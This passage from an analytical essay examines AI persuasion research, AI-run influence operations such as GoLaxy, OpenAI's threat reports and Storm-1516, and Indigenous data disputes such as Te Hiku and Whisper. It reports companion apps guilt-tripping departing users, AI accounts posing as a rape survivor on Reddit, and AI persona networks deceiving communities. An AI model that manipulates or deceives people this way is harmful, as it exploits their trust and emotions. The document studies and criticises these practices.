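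Before participants learned of the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 on average with sensing and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.66 to 2.17, but excludes zero. Over the whole session, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). These percentages include conversations held after participants had learned of the sensing, so they don't measure the effect of hidden sensing alone.

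The experiment also can't show that the body signals caused the difference, because the chatbot never received the instructions without the data. An instruction to choose a tone might make a chatbot more persuasive even if it knew nothing about the listener. The transcripts give some reason to suspect this. In conversations with sensing, an average of 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without sensing. It may have seemed more persuasive because it made more statements and asked fewer questions.

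A pilot study offers some evidence on the other side. Four researchers, who didn't know which version of the chatbot had written each reply, looked for signs that it had adapted to the person's emotion. They found them in 99.6% of judgements when the chatbot had both the data and the instruction to use them, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and 2.8% when it had only the data. So the data did change what the chatbot wrote. But a reply can visibly adapt to someone's emotion without persuading them, and the pilot didn't measure whether the chatbot had identified the emotion correctly. It may often have been wrong, because heart rate and similar signals don't reliably distinguish one emotion from another. A better experiment would keep the instructions in every conversation and sometimes give the chatbot another person's readings. If it were just as persuasive with those, then reading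 the listener's own body would not have made it more persuasive.

The effect of disclosure is just as hard to judge. Once participants knew about the sensing, the difference in ratings fell to 0.33 points and could have been due to chance. Those conversations always came last, because people can't forget what they have been told, so tiredness or familiarity could partly explain the change. Participants' movement towards the chatbot's position showed no comparable fall. One participant knew the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it", which suggests a general notice would be of limited help.

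The experiment had only 24 participants, most of whom spoke Mandarin during it, so the result justifies a larger study but not a policy. It is still worth taking seriously because watches and earbuds already collect some of the same signals and the experiment used an old chatbot.

### Companion apps

An AI can appeal to emotion without much skill at reading it. In a 2025 working paper, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to AI companions (chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner) on six popular apps. They found that roughly four in ten drew a manipulative reply. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and others ignored the goodbye or described the character holding the user back.

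The researchers then tried similar replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased how much people chatted after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did, and some people stayed only to object. The replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that used such tactics might lose customers in the long run.

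To send such a message, an app only has to detect that someone is leaving, which a simple program could do. Such messages can therefore influence people effectively with very little interpretation. An app that read people better could appeal to one user's guilt and another's curiosity, but these experiments don't show how much more effective that would be.

### Advertising based on conversations

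Advertisers have more use for detailed information, because they need to know what someone might buy as well as how to sell it. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the adverts and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect in December, though not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including health, religion and politics, to select adverts. It did not list bereavement or debt, so it isn't clear that the policy would protect the widow who asks what a burial costs.

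In the experiments, Matz and colleagues changed the wording of an advert that everyone would have seen, whereas Meta's policy changes who sees which advert. Showing an advert for hiking boots to someone who has just asked about hiking trails can increase sales even if its wording persuades nobody. The weak results for personalised wording therefore don't imply that information from conversations has little commercial value.

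*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Tang and colleagues in which people often failed to notice personalised adverts in a chatbot's replies unless the adverts were labelled. When they were labelled, people trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive, which gives a company that wants to keep its users' trust a reason to make the labels easy to miss.

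Two experiments by Meguellati and colleagues again suggest that AI is better at general appeals than at personal ones. In the first, 400 participants liked AI-written adverts aimed at their personality about as much as human-written ones. In the second, 800 participants preferred the AI's adverts 59.1% of the time when both the AI and the human writers used general techniques, such as appeals to authority or popularity. The experiments used different kinds of advert, so the comparison is only suggestive.

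### The Reddit experiment

Participants in laboratory studies have agreed to take part, which may make them more or less open to persuasion than usual. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid this problem by studying people without their consent. Over about four months ending in March 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. For some of the comments, a language model first inferred the age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views of the person being replied to from their posting history. The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

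The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and that users had come there to talk to people. They also noted that OpenAI had used material from the same forum to study persuasion without experimenting on its members. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment before posting it and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. After the protests, they decided not to publish the results.

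An early draft had reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments. The researchers counted a success when the person who started the discussion awarded a "delta", the forum's way of acknowledging a changed view. Deltas are a more natural measure than a questionnaire, but they come from people who had asked for counterarguments, and some of them may award deltas out of politeness.

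The false identities make the result harder to interpret. Someone who argues about sexual violence as a survivor has more authority than most other commenters, and a reader who is persuaded may be responding to the invented experience rather than to the argument. The draft covered both tailored and untailored comments, and even the least successful kind did about three times as well as human comments, so profiling can't explain the whole effect. The experiment does show that a small team could profile strangers from their public posts and argue with them for months before anyone on the forum found out.

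## Disinformation adapted to its audience

The Zurich researchers invented personas to study persuasion. Governments and the companies they hire invent them to win arguments, usually many at a time. In some campaigns, nearly everything the personas post is true, which makes it harder to say what is wrong with the posts.

### False content and false identities

Disinformation requires an intent to deceive, whereas misinformation is false content spread without that intent. A propagandist who invents a story that a polling station has closed is spreading disinformation, and a worried neighbour who passes it on is spreading misinformation. Propaganda is organised messaging on behalf of a cause or government. It can be open and accurate, as when a ministry publishes true figures about its new hospitals under its own name.

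True statements can also mislead. Suppose a man posts about every burglary by an immigrant in his town and none by anyone else. He writes nothing false, but his readers may conclude that immigrants commit most of the burglaries. His posts are disinformation if he knows this is untrue and wants people to believe it. If he believes it himself, he is misleading people in good faith.

A fake local resident who posts only accurate facts is a harder case. OpenAI described a similar campaign in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Operators probably in China posed as Americans from various backgrounds and complained on X that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They linked to genuine news stories about the price of generating capacity.

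Such a campaign can mislead readers even if it correctly explains why their bills have risen. If a persona writes "my bill has doubled", that is a lie, because the persona has no bill. If it only links to an article, it still gives the impression that a neighbour cares about the subject, and fifty such personas give the impression of a local movement. Together, the posts are then misleading even though no single post is false, so the campaign fits the definition of disinformation. A dissident who writes under a pseudonym also hides who she is, but she doesn't invent experiences or pose as many people.

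An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert campaign to change what a population believes or does, and it need not contain any false claims about the world. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert operations by their concealment of "the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". A fact-checker would approve every post about the electricity market, and only someone who could see who ran the accounts would find anything wrong.

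### The stages of an operation

Before language models, most large disinformation operations relied on staff or simple programs to post the same message from many accounts. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, Chinese state-backed accounts were easy to spot because they repeated identical lines and reused stock photographs, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. AI's interpretive ability changes some stages of this work much more than others.

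A disinformation operation begins by choosing an audience. Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist now at Vanderbilt University, told The Record that a decade ago he would group people by 10 or 20 variables, such as region, race and income, and that this "was considered good enough". A language model that reads people's posts can group them by what worries them. For example, it could pick out people in a region who distrust the water company, whatever their age or party.

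The operators then have to learn what these people care about and how they talk. This used to require someone who knew the place, and such people are scarce. Ohlberg (2026) notes in *Outsourcing Influence*, a German Marshall Fund report, that Chinese firms have few staff with the necessary foreign languages. A model can summarise months of a town's public discussions, including which councillor people blame and what they call the new bypass. It is still likely to make mistakes with recent slang and private jokes.

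Bulk posting campaigns used the same text for everyone, often badly translated. A model can present the same claim about a dam as a farmer's worry about irrigation or a taxpayer's complaint about waste. Experiments on personalised messages suggest that this tailoring adds little to a message's persuasiveness on average. Fluency may matter more, because clumsy language can reveal a foreign author before readers consider the argument.

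A persona also needs a past, a daily life and consistent opinions. One employee can maintain only a few personas, but software can store what each one has said and write its everyday remarks. Someone still has to open the accounts and keep the platform from closing them, which has little to do with understanding people.

Language models change disinformation most in conversation. A bulk account that posted a slogan usually had no reply for anyone who objected. A persona based on a language model can answer the objection, sympathise, or drop the subject and return to it the next week. Human trolls could always do this, but each conversation took an employee's time.

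Finally, the operators measure the response. Counts of likes and shares don't distinguish agreement from mockery, but a model that reads the replies can often tell them apart. Operators still have an incentive to exaggerate their impact, however. Russian operatives who used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors took credit for events they had not caused, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

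### GoLaxy

The most detailed plan for an operation of this kind comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research institute. In April 2025 a colleague sent Goldstein a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents in Mandarin. He first pasted passages into a language model to read them, then enlisted Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin. Vanderbilt has since published the archive as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

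The plan was to collect people's social media posts, build psychological profiles from them, and use DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to run personas tailored to particular targets. Benson told The Record that he was most struck by "the adaptability of the personas". If the system worked as described, it would use interpretation at every stage, from choosing targets to talking to them.

It is less clear what GoLaxy actually did. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that the company had built profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The profiles show that GoLaxy collected data on these people, but not that it tried to influence them. The documents also describe personas operating in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied the claims when the New York Times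 asked about them, and Goldstein saw pages disappear from the company's website, including a section on its relations with government.

Ohlberg's account of GoLaxy's abilities is more modest. Researchers who examined the fake accounts in the files found them at an early stage of development and saw no sign of sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook, was short of money, and referred to Western platforms as "uncontrolled overseas environments". None of the published analyses measures whether GoLaxy's personas changed anyone's opinion.

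Another reason for caution is that the company has a commercial incentive to exaggerate what its products can do. Since 2016, a central government directive has required Chinese public bodies at every level to respond promptly to surges of online criticism, and Ohlberg describes the large, competitive industry that sells them monitoring and commenting systems. Officials who buy these systems have to show their superiors that they are managing opinion, and may be satisfied with evidence of activity.

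Goldstein and Benson see the documents as proof that AI propaganda has arrived. Ohlberg thinks such systems are still flawed but expects generative AI to help Chinese firms overcome their difficulties abroad. The language models available to GoLaxy have improved greatly since the leak, which should help with idiom and conversation but not, by itself, with funding or Facebook's account closures.

### What AI companies have caught

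Companies that run chatbots can see an operator's drafts, plans and reports to superiors, which outside researchers almost never see. But they see only the operators they catch, who may be the careless ones. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026), an analysis for the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, therefore describes threat reports as "a glimpse" of changing tactics. The companies also want to look vigilant. OpenAI had a further interest in the campaign about electricity bills, because it needs the data centres that the personas were attacking.

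One planning document from that campaign's operators described how to build trustworthy Facebook personas with everyday lives, have them support each other's posts, and test which topics and formats worked with which audiences. But on X, OpenAI found mostly short comments and cartoons that attracted little or no response. It gave the activity the lowest of six ratings on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. That rating means the activity stayed on one platform and did not reach new communities.

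The same operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and drafted messages urging a former Chinese police officer who lived there to talk about America's "dark side". If this had worked, a real person would have spread the operators' propaganda to an existing audience. OpenAI called the tactic apparently novel and reported no sign that it succeeded.

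Refusals by one chatbot have limited effect on operations like these. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The wider effort relied on Chinese models that the operators could run on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see requests or refuse them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

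Google reported a similar pattern in January 2025. Influence operators, most of them Iranian, were using its Gemini model to research, write and translate, which saved them time but gave them no new abilities. A case Anthropic described that spring came closer to GoLaxy's plan. A commercial service used Anthropic's model, Claude, to run more than 100 personas for several clients and to decide when each should comment on, like or share a real user's post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operators seem to have preferred long-term contact to wide attention.

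### Fake institutions and fake journalists

Two operations that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, reached further. In one, Russian operatives said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera, who led a movement for Ukrainian independence around the time of the Second World War, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

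A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event had taken place. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating measures how far a story spread, not whether Poles changed their view of Ukraine.

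The trick depended on knowing that a name that meant little to a school in Lima would anger people in Warsaw. There is little sign that AI supplied this cultural understanding, which is the kind that worries critics of interpretive AI. The operatives used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the work published by their fake research centre was original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. The operatives may have used other models that OpenAI couldn't see. Even so, the case suggests that people who understand a culture can exploit it without much help from AI.

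AI contributed more to the Iranian operation. The operators used ChatGPT to invent seven authors and to pitch and polish long articles in their names, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. They published almost 100 of these articles. At least 21 appeared in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, and others appeared in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can post. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write convincingly a few years ago.

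NPR also reports OpenAI's finding that attempts to place stories in established outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts did. The number of people who read and believed the articles is unknown. But the Iranian case shows one way better writing leads to wider distribution, because an editor who would reject a clumsy article may accept a fluent one.

### A campaign with a measured effect

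Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren have measured how one Russian campaign, Storm-1516, affected public conversation, and they explain the study in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Its operators invent a story, place it online, and use social media influencers to introduce it to communities inclined to believe it. Real people then repeat the story without knowing where it came from.

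The researchers followed 11 false stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had supposedly bought. Many of the stories contained a word, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", that hardly anyone had previously used in connection with him. The researchers could therefore compare the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that contained the word before and after the story appeared. In the week after a story appeared, an average of about 8% of all posts about him concerned it.

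That is a large share for an invented story, but it doesn't measure belief, because people who mocked the Cartier story also had to use the word. The researchers chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than the campaign's average story. Linvill argues that persuasion may not be the aim, since politicians who see a subject everywhere may assume that voters care about it.

For this method, the Russians needed stories that hostile communities would enjoy and influencers whom those communities already followed. They did not need to analyse individuals. Interpretive AI might help choose the stories, but much of the method's effect came from the influencers.

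### The 2026 US midterm elections

AI-made material became common in American campaigns in 2026, much of it from domestic sources. By October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project considered its total almost certainly too low. The figures come from *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in showing American elections in disorder.

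Some of the adverts were plainly deceptive. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". An advertiser can make an advert like this without knowing anything about individual viewers, because it plays on a prejudice the advertiser expects many voters to share. The dollar figure measures campaign spending, not how many votes the adverts changed.

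Few people discussed the election with a chatbot. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used one for information about it. The paper also cites a researcher who found that people asked chatbots for facts much more often than for advice on whom to support. Answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly accurate, about 92% to 95% of the time, but less often in Spanish. Election officials worried mainly about such errors and about AI content weakening trust in elections.

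AI summaries in search engines reach more people than chatbots do, and they have given propagandists another way to spread false claims. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who would distrust an anonymous video might believe the same claim in a search summary.

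This harm came from AI that interpreted its sources badly. A system that recognised the video as a probable smear would have protected voters, so better interpretation would make this form of disinformation less effective. Current systems already recognise some disinformation. In Brennan Center tests between February and August 2026, chatbots consistently rejected well-known election conspiracy theories, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even material they had produced themselves.

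Foreign operations may also have gone unnoticed. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies before the vote. With fewer people looking for operations and comparing findings, a lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that none took place.

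### The case that fears are overstated

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), the best-known sceptics, Simon, Altay and Mercier, examine fears that generative AI will increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of false content, and conclude that all three are overblown.

On quantity, they argue that the internet already held far more false stories than anyone could read, and that most people saw few of them because they followed mainstream news or paid little attention to politics. Those who read many usually went looking for them, often because they distrusted institutions or felt strongly about their own side. If demand limits how many false stories people read, a thousand more will mostly compete with existing ones for the same readers.

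The quality of disinformation matters less than it seems, they argue, because crude methods already work. A genuine photograph with a false caption can convince people who want to believe it. Polish may even make disinformation less effective, since producers often want their material to look simple or authentic, like something an ordinary person filmed on a phone.

A personalised message has to reach the person it was written for. Generative AI writes the message but does little to improve the advertising systems and data used to deliver it. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, adds that microtargeting has limited effects on most people because they don't pay attention to the messages.

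Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, tested this view against the elections of 2024, for which many commentators had predicted a flood of AI deception. They found that the predicted effects did not appear and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators produce and translate material but did not solve their main problem, which was getting it to people in a credible way.

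Much of the later evidence supports them. The personas that complained about electricity bills wrote fluent English about a real public concern, but hardly anyone read them. Storm-1516 succeeded by using paid influencers and reaching communities that wanted its stories. The argument about quality is weaker, because the Iranian articles got past editors who might have rejected worse ones. The comparison with 2024 is also dated, because campaigns spent heavily on AI adverts two years later, though heavy spending doesn't make adverts persuasive.

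### Conversation and small groups

Those who remain worried reply that the sceptics' argument applies to broadcasting, and that AI personas can do more than broadcast. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that work together and adapt to the people around them by imitating human social behaviour. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes these swarms from botnets and from personas directed by people. A swarm's agents keep fairly stable identities, share information, respond to feedback and pursue a goal with some independence. The components already exist, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

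The reply is strongest in small groups, where attention is easier to get. Suppose 12 of a neighbourhood group's 60 members post regularly. Three personas that joined and posted as often would make up a fifth of the active voices. Members would read them because they read everyone, and might come to think their neighbours' opinions had shifted. Demand for false stories would matter less, because people join such a group for company and practical advice, and a persona could offer both for months before it mentioned politics.

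Distribution is difficult with this approach too. To reach 100,000 people in groups of 60, an operator would need to enter about 1,700 groups with some 5,000 personas. AI could write all their messages, but each persona would still need an account that survived the platform's checks and a group willing to admit it. GoLaxy struggled with the accounts. Neighbours may also meet in person and realise that none of them has ever seen the newcomer. Infiltration therefore seems most practical against a small number of valuable targets, such as the organisers of a protest, or in online communities whose members don't expect to meet.

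Social media companies hold data that could help settle the disagreement. When they remove a network of fake accounts, they know which groups the accounts had joined, who replied to them and when they were removed. Researchers with access to these records could compare those groups with similar ones that the accounts had not joined, before and after the removal. If the sceptics are right, most people who engaged with the accounts will have agreed with them already, and the groups will look much alike. If Schroeder and colleagues are right, members of the infiltrated groups should have changed their opinions, or at least their beliefs about what other members think.

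Researchers would need an experiment to separate the effect of an AI's interpretation from the effect of its mere presence. Volunteers could join discussion groups for several weeks, knowing that some groups might contain AI members. The researchers would randomly assign each group no AI members, AI members that posted prepared messages, or AI members that adapted to the conversation. The warning would make volunteers more suspicious than usual, but equally so in every group.

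Warren and Linvill's method can't replace such studies because it relies on a false story introducing a word that researchers can count, as one about Cartier jewellery did. A persona that chats accurately about electricity prices, in the same words as its neighbours, introduces no such word.

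## Cultural exploitation: taking a community's meanings without consent

The fake neighbours in an influence operation borrow a community's way of talking so that its members will trust them. Other outsiders want a community's words, songs or stories for their own sake, and may never speak to its members at all. Cultural exploitation includes both taking a community's meanings without its consent and using them as leverage on its members. An invented funeral song shows how these differ from three things that people often confuse with them:

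| | What might happen to the song |
|---|---|
| Taking | A company trains a music generator on recordings of the song without asking, and sells what it produces |
| Leverage | A lender quotes the song in adverts aimed at bereaved members |
| Misrepresentation | A chatbot tells schoolchildren that people sing it at weddings |
| Homogenisation | Singers learn the version that AI systems play, and regional versions die out |
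| Ordinary exchange | A foreign singer learns it from local musicians, who are glad to teach her |

Misrepresentation can do harm even if everyone has consented. In *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language*, Dalton-Reedy (2026) reports a warning from Catherine Greenwood, chair of the New Zealand Sign Language Board, that AI errors in signing would be very risky in hospitals and courts. Mistranslated evidence could harm a Deaf witness even if the people who supplied the training videos had agreed to take part.

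Homogenisation, too, can happen even when a community consents. Pam (2026) reports in *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* that ChatGPT writes fluent Māori, but in the standard form that schools and national television use. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, told the Waikato Herald that much of the language's richness lies in its dialects. Guilbeault and colleagues write that when many institutions rely on systems trained on similar data, their decisions can also become more alike.

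The argument that AI makes cultural exploitation worse has three premises:

1. Communities have a claim over some of the knowledge their members share.
2. Training AI on that knowledge without consent violates the claim.
3. Systems that interpret the knowledge better extract more value from it, and more influence over the community.

### Whether a community can own what it knows

Copyright gives communities little control over their shared culture. It protects particular works by identifiable authors for a limited time, so it rarely covers an old song with no known composer, and it doesn't cover a language or a general style. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples goes further, giving Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, although the declaration doesn't bind states as a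 treaty would.

The philosopher James O. Young is sceptical about cultural ownership. In *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts* (2008), he separates taking an object, such as a carving, from reusing content, such as a story or a style. A guitarist who copies a blues riff, unlike someone who takes a carving, doesn't stop others from using it. Young concludes that most borrowing of content isn't theft, though it can still be wrong if it harms the culture or causes profound offence, meaning offence that strikes at people's sense of who they are. He thinks the value of the resulting work can sometimes outweigh this. AI makes the question of harm more important, because a painter may lose customers when an image generator copies her style, even though she can still paint in it.

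In *Cultural Appropriation Without Cultural Essentialism?* (2016), Erich Hatala Matthes argues that cultural appropriation does harm when it adds to the ways people already silence or misrepresent a marginalised group, for example when audiences believe an outsider's account over the members' own. He also warns that objections to appropriation can imply that a culture has a fixed essence, because they sort people into insiders and outsiders. This is hard on members who don't fit that essence.

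In *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups* (2019), C. Thi Nguyen and Matthew Strohl argue that a group's objection to appropriation can carry weight even if the group doesn't own what was used and suffers no separate harm. They compare groups to couples and friends. If a colleague started using a couple's private nickname for each other, the couple could reasonably ask him to stop, even though they could still use it themselves. Groups also have practices that help hold them together, and this gives outsiders a reason to respect their wishes about those practices. The argument works best when the group broadly agrees on what it wants.

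These accounts support a community's claim to some of its shared knowledge, but not to everything its members say. The claim is strong for a chant that only certain families may perform, and weak for vocabulary that anyone can learn at an evening class. Speech recordings fall somewhere between, and the best-documented dispute is about them.

### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

Te Hiku Media is a radio station and technology organisation that belongs to five Māori tribes in New Zealand's far north. Since the 1990s it has recorded elders who grew up speaking Māori, so that younger people can learn from them. Transcribing the recordings by hand was slow, so Te Hiku decided to teach computers the language. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes how Te Hiku trained its first speech recognition software on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech from a community campaign.

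In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. This included 1,381 hours of Māori, according to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. Members of Te Hiku's team objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), asking of such projects "where did they get their indigenous data from" and who gave the developers the right to build something from it and release it (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment.

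Te Hiku's complaint was about who decides and who benefits. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context that it was up to Māori whether Apple's assistant Siri should speak their language, and that Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. Te Hiku had built speech recognition itself and did not object to the technology. A leak of private stories was not the main problem either, since a transcription model is designed to write down new speech, not to repeat the recordings it learned from.

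The objection seems to have changed little at OpenAI. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a user asked for consultation with Māori and for new versions of Whisper trained without their language (mmitchell, in *Māori language governance & removal*). The first reply pointed out that the user had posted the request under an English-only version. Duncan and colleagues later tested a newer Whisper on Māori speech, so OpenAI had evidently not removed the language.

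The CARE principles offer one way to judge the case. Indigenous researchers and their allies drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in 2018 (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020, *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*). CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles complement the older FAIR principles, which hold that research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE also covers whose purposes the data serve and who has the power to refuse.

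Te Hiku's complaint about Whisper was that Māori had no authority over how developers used their speech. OpenAI released Whisper openly for anyone to use and build on, including Māori speakers, so there may have been some collective benefit. But Carroll and colleagues hold that data governance must address all four principles, so on their view useful software wouldn't make up for the lack of control.

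### Who can consent, and to what

A developer cannot ask every member of a culture for consent, and the members would disagree. One person's consent may not be enough, because many people hold information about a family or tribe at once. Shedlock, an interviewee in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, calls such information "inherently collective". But if consent had to be unanimous, any member could stop all the others from publishing in their own language.

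Te Hiku sought authority from a smaller group for a particular purpose. According to the station's own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions at a 2013 meeting that set the direction of its digital work. This gives Te Hiku a much better mandate than a foreign company has, but doesn't entitle it to speak for all Māori. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that their test recordings favour the far north's dialect. Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, argues that discussions of Māori data have relied on European views of Māori society and overlooked traditional models of property. He has proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku's original one.

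It helps to seek consent for particular material instead of a whole culture. Carroll and colleagues quote a Smithsonian Institution policy recognising that some material may be the private domain of particular individuals or clans. A developer who wants to use a clan's chant can ask that clan. If a developer has scraped so many websites that it can't work out whom to ask, the problem is how it collected the data, and this doesn't show that consent is impossible.

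Developers may reply that the audio was already public, and making something public does permit some uses. Te Hiku broadcast its interviews so that people could learn from the elders' speech, and a listener who later earned a living as a translator would not have wronged anyone. A developer could argue that its model learned from the broadcasts in the same way.

An elder who gave a broadcast interview in the 1990s knew that people would listen to it, but could hardly have foreseen that a company overseas might use it to build software. A model can also do the work of thousands of translators without the ties or obligations to the community that a human translator might have. These are good reasons to think that making a recording public doesn't give permission for every use, but they don't make every unapproved use wrong. For example, a linguist who measures vowels in the same recording is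 unlikely to take anything the speaker would miss.

Some people have given permission without meaning to. Te Hiku points out that anyone who uploads material to Google's services gives Google the right to make derivative works from it. A family that shares a grandmother's stories this way may have granted that right without realising it, and without her consent.

### Whether exclusion leaves small languages behind

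If companies left out every language whose speakers had not consented, those speakers could get worse captions, translation and search than everyone else. Prabhakaran and colleagues count such poor service as a harm in itself, especially to cultures that are already marginalised. Te Hiku acknowledges that fear of exploitation can also lead people to withhold knowledge even from members of their own community, which stops it from being passed on.

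Te Hiku's results suggest that a community can sometimes avoid this choice. The word error rate of its software fell from 27% in the first version to 10% in the version that Duncan and colleagues describe. Te Hiku's model had 120 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), compared with 1,550 million in the larger Whisper models.

Knowledge of the language mattered for testing as well as training. FLEURS, a widely used set of test recordings, has only four Māori speakers, and Duncan and colleagues judged that two of them pronounced the language poorly. Its translator used *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight, to describe heavy traffic. As Te Hiku's software got better at understanding elderly native speakers, its score on FLEURS got worse. A company that relied on FLEURS would have mistaken this improvement for a decline. Outsiders can't easily check Te Hiku's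 own figures, because it withholds its test recordings to keep them under the community's control.

Other tools need less data than developers once assumed. According to *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a longer copy of the article that Pam quotes, Keegan and a colleague built a synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings, with a word error rate of 6.78%. The voice can run offline on an ordinary computer, so users don't have to send their speech to a company.

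Most communities have less to start from than Te Hiku, which had three decades of recordings, government funding and a public that trusted it. Te Hiku's Papa Reo project aims to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools and keep their data, as Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* explains. Until such help arrives, a community with few speakers and no engineers might reasonably prefer an imperfect commercial tool to none. That is a reason to let each community decide, but it doesn't justify a company deciding for it.

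### Imitated people and styles

People can also use AI to profit from a culture without copying any particular recording. In early 2026, an AI-generated wildlife presenter called the Bush Legend attracted a large audience on social media. The character looked like an Aboriginal man, but reports traced the accounts to a creator in New Zealand. Indigenous critics, including Tamika Worrell of Macquarie University, compared it to blackface. In one video, the character replied that he wasn't there to represent any culture and told viewers who disliked the videos to scroll past.

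Young's account makes it hard to say what the creator stole, because no one owns a physical appearance or an interest in snakes. Matthes's account fits the case better. Viewers were listening to a wildlife guide who appeared to be Aboriginal but whom no Aboriginal person controlled, while real Aboriginal presenters competed for the same viewers.

In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users turned huge numbers of family photographs and memes into pictures that resembled the films of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company. Many artists objected. OpenAI said it would refuse requests to imitate individual living artists but allow broader studio styles. That October, a Japanese trade body whose members include Ghibli wrote to OpenAI about its video generator, Sora 2, and asked OpenAI to stop training on members' work without permission.

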